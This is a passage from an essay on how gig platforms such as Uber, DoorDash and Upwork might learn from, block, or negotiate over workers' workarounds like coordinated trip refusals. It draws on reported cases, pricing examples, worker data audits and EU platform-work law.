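Suppose an offer starts at $3 and rises by 50 cents after each refusal (Bloomberg does not give the real increments). It reaches $7 after eight refusals. If a tenth of local drivers are outside the group and accept anything, the chance that eight drivers in a row refuse is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. If three tenths are outside, the chance is about 6 percent. The final pay then depends largely on how many drivers have joined the group, not on what a delivery costs them. New drivers, whom DoorDash attracted with bonuses, therefore threatened the strategy. Members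 said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg found no reliable way to measure the effect.

Refusals can still be informative after workers have adapted. Workers have long withheld labour to get better pay, and an employer can learn from a strike how strongly they feel. A #DeclineNow refusal is closer to an offer in a negotiation than to one driver's private estimate of what a delivery is worth, and DoorDash could respond to it as an offer.

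### Why workers hide their tricks

Contract theory also explains why people keep workarounds secret. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party may stay silent about a gap in a contract because raising it would reveal information the other side could use. Roy's machinists hid how fast they could work for this reason. Ferrari and Graham report that after the press covered the log-offs at Reagan National Airport, drivers warned each other, "don't talk about Surge Club".

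Companies have given workers reason to be cautious about revealing their workarounds. Ferrari and Graham describe companies that build software to detect modified driver apps and encourage drivers to report each other, which damages the trust that workers need to share advice. They also describe Upwork, a freelancing site that takes a screenshot of a worker's computer at a random moment in every ten-minute period. One worker waited for the screenshot and then did something else for up to nine minutes. If Upwork learned of this, it could take screenshots more often, which would reduce privacy even for workers who had never used the trick.

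Watching workers closely may also leave the employer with less to learn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a 1997 model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an employer has the right to overrule a worker. If the employer also has the information to do so, the worker has less reason to look for better methods, because the employer may override whatever the worker finds. A stower who expects Amazon to turn every time-saving trick into a higher target has little reason to invent one, or at least to let Amazon see it.

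An employer could promise not to punish workers for the workarounds it studies, or not to raise targets because of them. But workers usually can't check such a promise, as Amazon's staff found with token counts. A union or research group could instead collect the workarounds and report only the faults they expose. Upwork, for example, might learn that screenshots are a poor measure of work without learning how to block the workaround. This would protect workers better, although a detailed description of a fault often reveals the workaround.

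### Consent

Agreeing to use a system does not mean agreeing to train it. Ferrari and Graham give the example of a ride-hailing company that sends a few drivers along an untested route to collect data about it. The drivers may lose time, and the company neither tells them about the test nor pays them for it.

A company can defend learning from workarounds by arguing that its terms of service mention the practice and that every business learns from its staff. This argument is weak for a driver who would have to give up the income to refuse, but stronger for a chatbot user who can switch off training in the settings and carry on as before.

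Individual consent would not be enough even if it were freely given. If one driver in a hundred agrees to let Uber study a trick, Uber can block it for the other 99. Because the decision affects the whole group, it makes more sense for the group to decide, for example through a vote or an elected representative. That would be slow, and it would give a majority power over the colleagues who depend on the trick most.

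### A driver who declines unprofitable trips

These objections do not rule out learning from workarounds, but they leave open how a company should respond to one. It could train the system on the behaviour, change the proxy or rule that led to it, block the workaround, or negotiate with the people affected. Uber's experience in California is a good test because the company tried more than one of these responses.

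In January 2020 Uber began showing Californian drivers the estimated fare and destination before they accepted a trip, as it announced in *Keeping you in the driver's seat*. It also let them refuse trips without penalty, and later let them set their own prices as a multiple of the normal fare. Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers* describes these changes as a way around a state law that required companies to treat gig workers like employees. In November 2020 voters exempted Uber from that requirement, which removed the legal reason for the changes.

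By the following spring, Uber said, a third of its California drivers were declining more than 80 percent of requests. Pixel Envy's *Uber May Stop Letting Drivers See Destinations and Name Prices in California* quotes a San Francisco Chronicle report that about a fifth of would-be passengers ended up without a ride, seven times the earlier share. These figures do not show how much harm the refusals did, because the pandemic had also reduced the number of drivers and Uber, which supplied the figures, wanted to end the policy.

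Suppose one of these drivers gets an offer of $8 for a trip that takes half an hour, including the drive to the passenger, and uses $3 of fuel. That leaves $5, or $10 an hour, and the driver declines.

A model trained on past refusals could learn how likely each driver is to accept each offer. Suppose it predicts that a driver with savings would take a trip one time in five, and a driver with rent due would take it four times in five. If the company wants the trip accepted as cheaply as possible, the model should send it to the second driver at $8. If the company wants every driver to earn at least $15 an hour after fuel, the model should offer $10.50 to anyone. The same refusals could be used for either policy, so they don't determine which one the company should choose.

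Critics expect companies to choose the cheaper option. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch warned that an opaque pay system could learn the lowest rate a driver would accept. *Taken for a Ride* (Smythe, 2025) reports that Uber's chief executive told investors the company could do better at "targeting different trips to different drivers", based on their preferences or behaviour. It also reports Uber's denial that it uses data gathered from drivers to set their pay. In a test Smythe describes, seven drivers in Los Angeles put their phones side by side. Uber offered the same ride to more than one of them 46 times, and the pay differed in 63 percent of those cases. Uber blamed small errors in the phones' locations, and the test does not establish the cause.

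*Changing the proxy or rule.* Uber could pay for the drive to the passenger or raise the fare for short trips. The $8 trip would then be worth taking for any driver, whatever their savings. Someone has to pay for this, and passengers may refuse. Uber said in *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) that 80 percent of passengers matched with a driver who charged more than the normal fare declined and did not request another ride. Uber could instead take a smaller share of the fare, an option the drivers' multiplier did not test.

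The Californian changes also suggest that better information is not enough. Seeing that a trip was unprofitable gave drivers more reason to decline it but did not improve the trip.

A company can respond to a workaround by blocking it. In May 2021 Uber stopped showing fares and destinations to Californian drivers who had accepted fewer than five of their last ten requests. It counted cancellations as refusals and said the rule helped with pick-up times, which had risen by 56 percent. A driver who finds only two requests in ten worth taking has to accept three more to keep seeing the details. If each of those three leaves the driver $2 worse off than waiting, the information costs $6 for every ten requests. The acceptance rate rises, and a manager who looked only at that rate could conclude that drivers liked the trips more.

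Blocking a workaround is easier to defend when the workaround harms other people. If drivers avoid a neighbourhood because of who lives there, paying them more would reward them for refusing, and training the system on their refusals would make the service worse for residents.

Uber could also negotiate minimum pay and acceptable reasons for refusal with drivers' representatives. Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers*, held interviews, focus groups and design sessions in which drivers worked out their own changes to ride-hailing apps. The drivers asked for clearer information, incentives set jointly with the company, tools that use their data to protect their well-being, and a way to pool data with other drivers. They also considered the interests of companies and customers. This is evidence against the worry that workers would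 only ask for more money, but companies don't have to adopt what drivers propose in a design session.

The table shows how the four responses would probably treat two drivers who press the same button for different reasons.

| Response | Driver declines because the trip pays too little | Driver declines to avoid a neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the behaviour | Pay rises, or the trip goes to someone who needs money more | Residents wait longer or pay more |
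| Change the rule | The trip becomes worth taking | Little changes, because pay was not the reason |
| Block the behaviour | The driver takes it at a loss or logs off | Residents are more likely to get a ride |
| Negotiate | Pay rises if drivers have enough bargaining power | The result depends on whether residents have a say |

A company can train on refusals or block them without finding out why drivers declined, which makes both responses convenient but risky.

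### What negotiation requires

Drivers cannot bargain over pay that is hidden from them. Zhang, one of the researchers behind the design sessions, argues in *Demystifying Technology for Policymaking* (2024) that drivers' stories often fail to persuade policymakers, who want data linking harms to the company's actions. She recommends that workers pool their records and audit the company together.

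Binns and colleagues did this in Britain with the Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group. Drivers used their legal right to obtain the data Uber held on them, and 258 contributed records of 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers helped decide what to measure. The researchers removed names and disguised the drivers' identity numbers before analysing the records. Using these records avoids much of the problem of secrecy, because Uber already had them.

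Uber introduced variable pricing in London in early 2023. University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025) reports that Uber's share of fares rose by about four percentage points, from 25 to 29 percent. Sharp adds that 93 of 114 drivers earned less afterwards and 21 earned more. The drivers volunteered, so they may not be typical, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from everything else that changed. But the comparison gives drivers stronger evidence to use in a negotiation than a list of refused trips.

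Variable pay also makes bargaining harder. A union normally bargains over a rate that applies to everyone, and Sharp argues that no such rate exists when each driver gets a different offer. An hourly minimum that counts waiting time would restore a common rate.

The law may help in the European Union, where about 43 million people work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The Platform Work Directive requires companies to explain their automated systems and gives workers a right to human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). But only four member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

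Negotiation could also make training on workarounds less dangerous. If drivers and Uber had agreed that a half-hour trip must pay at least $10.50, a model could no longer use refusals to find a driver who would take it for $8. It could still learn that one driver likes airport trips and another prefers to end the day near home, and offer them trips that suit those preferences.
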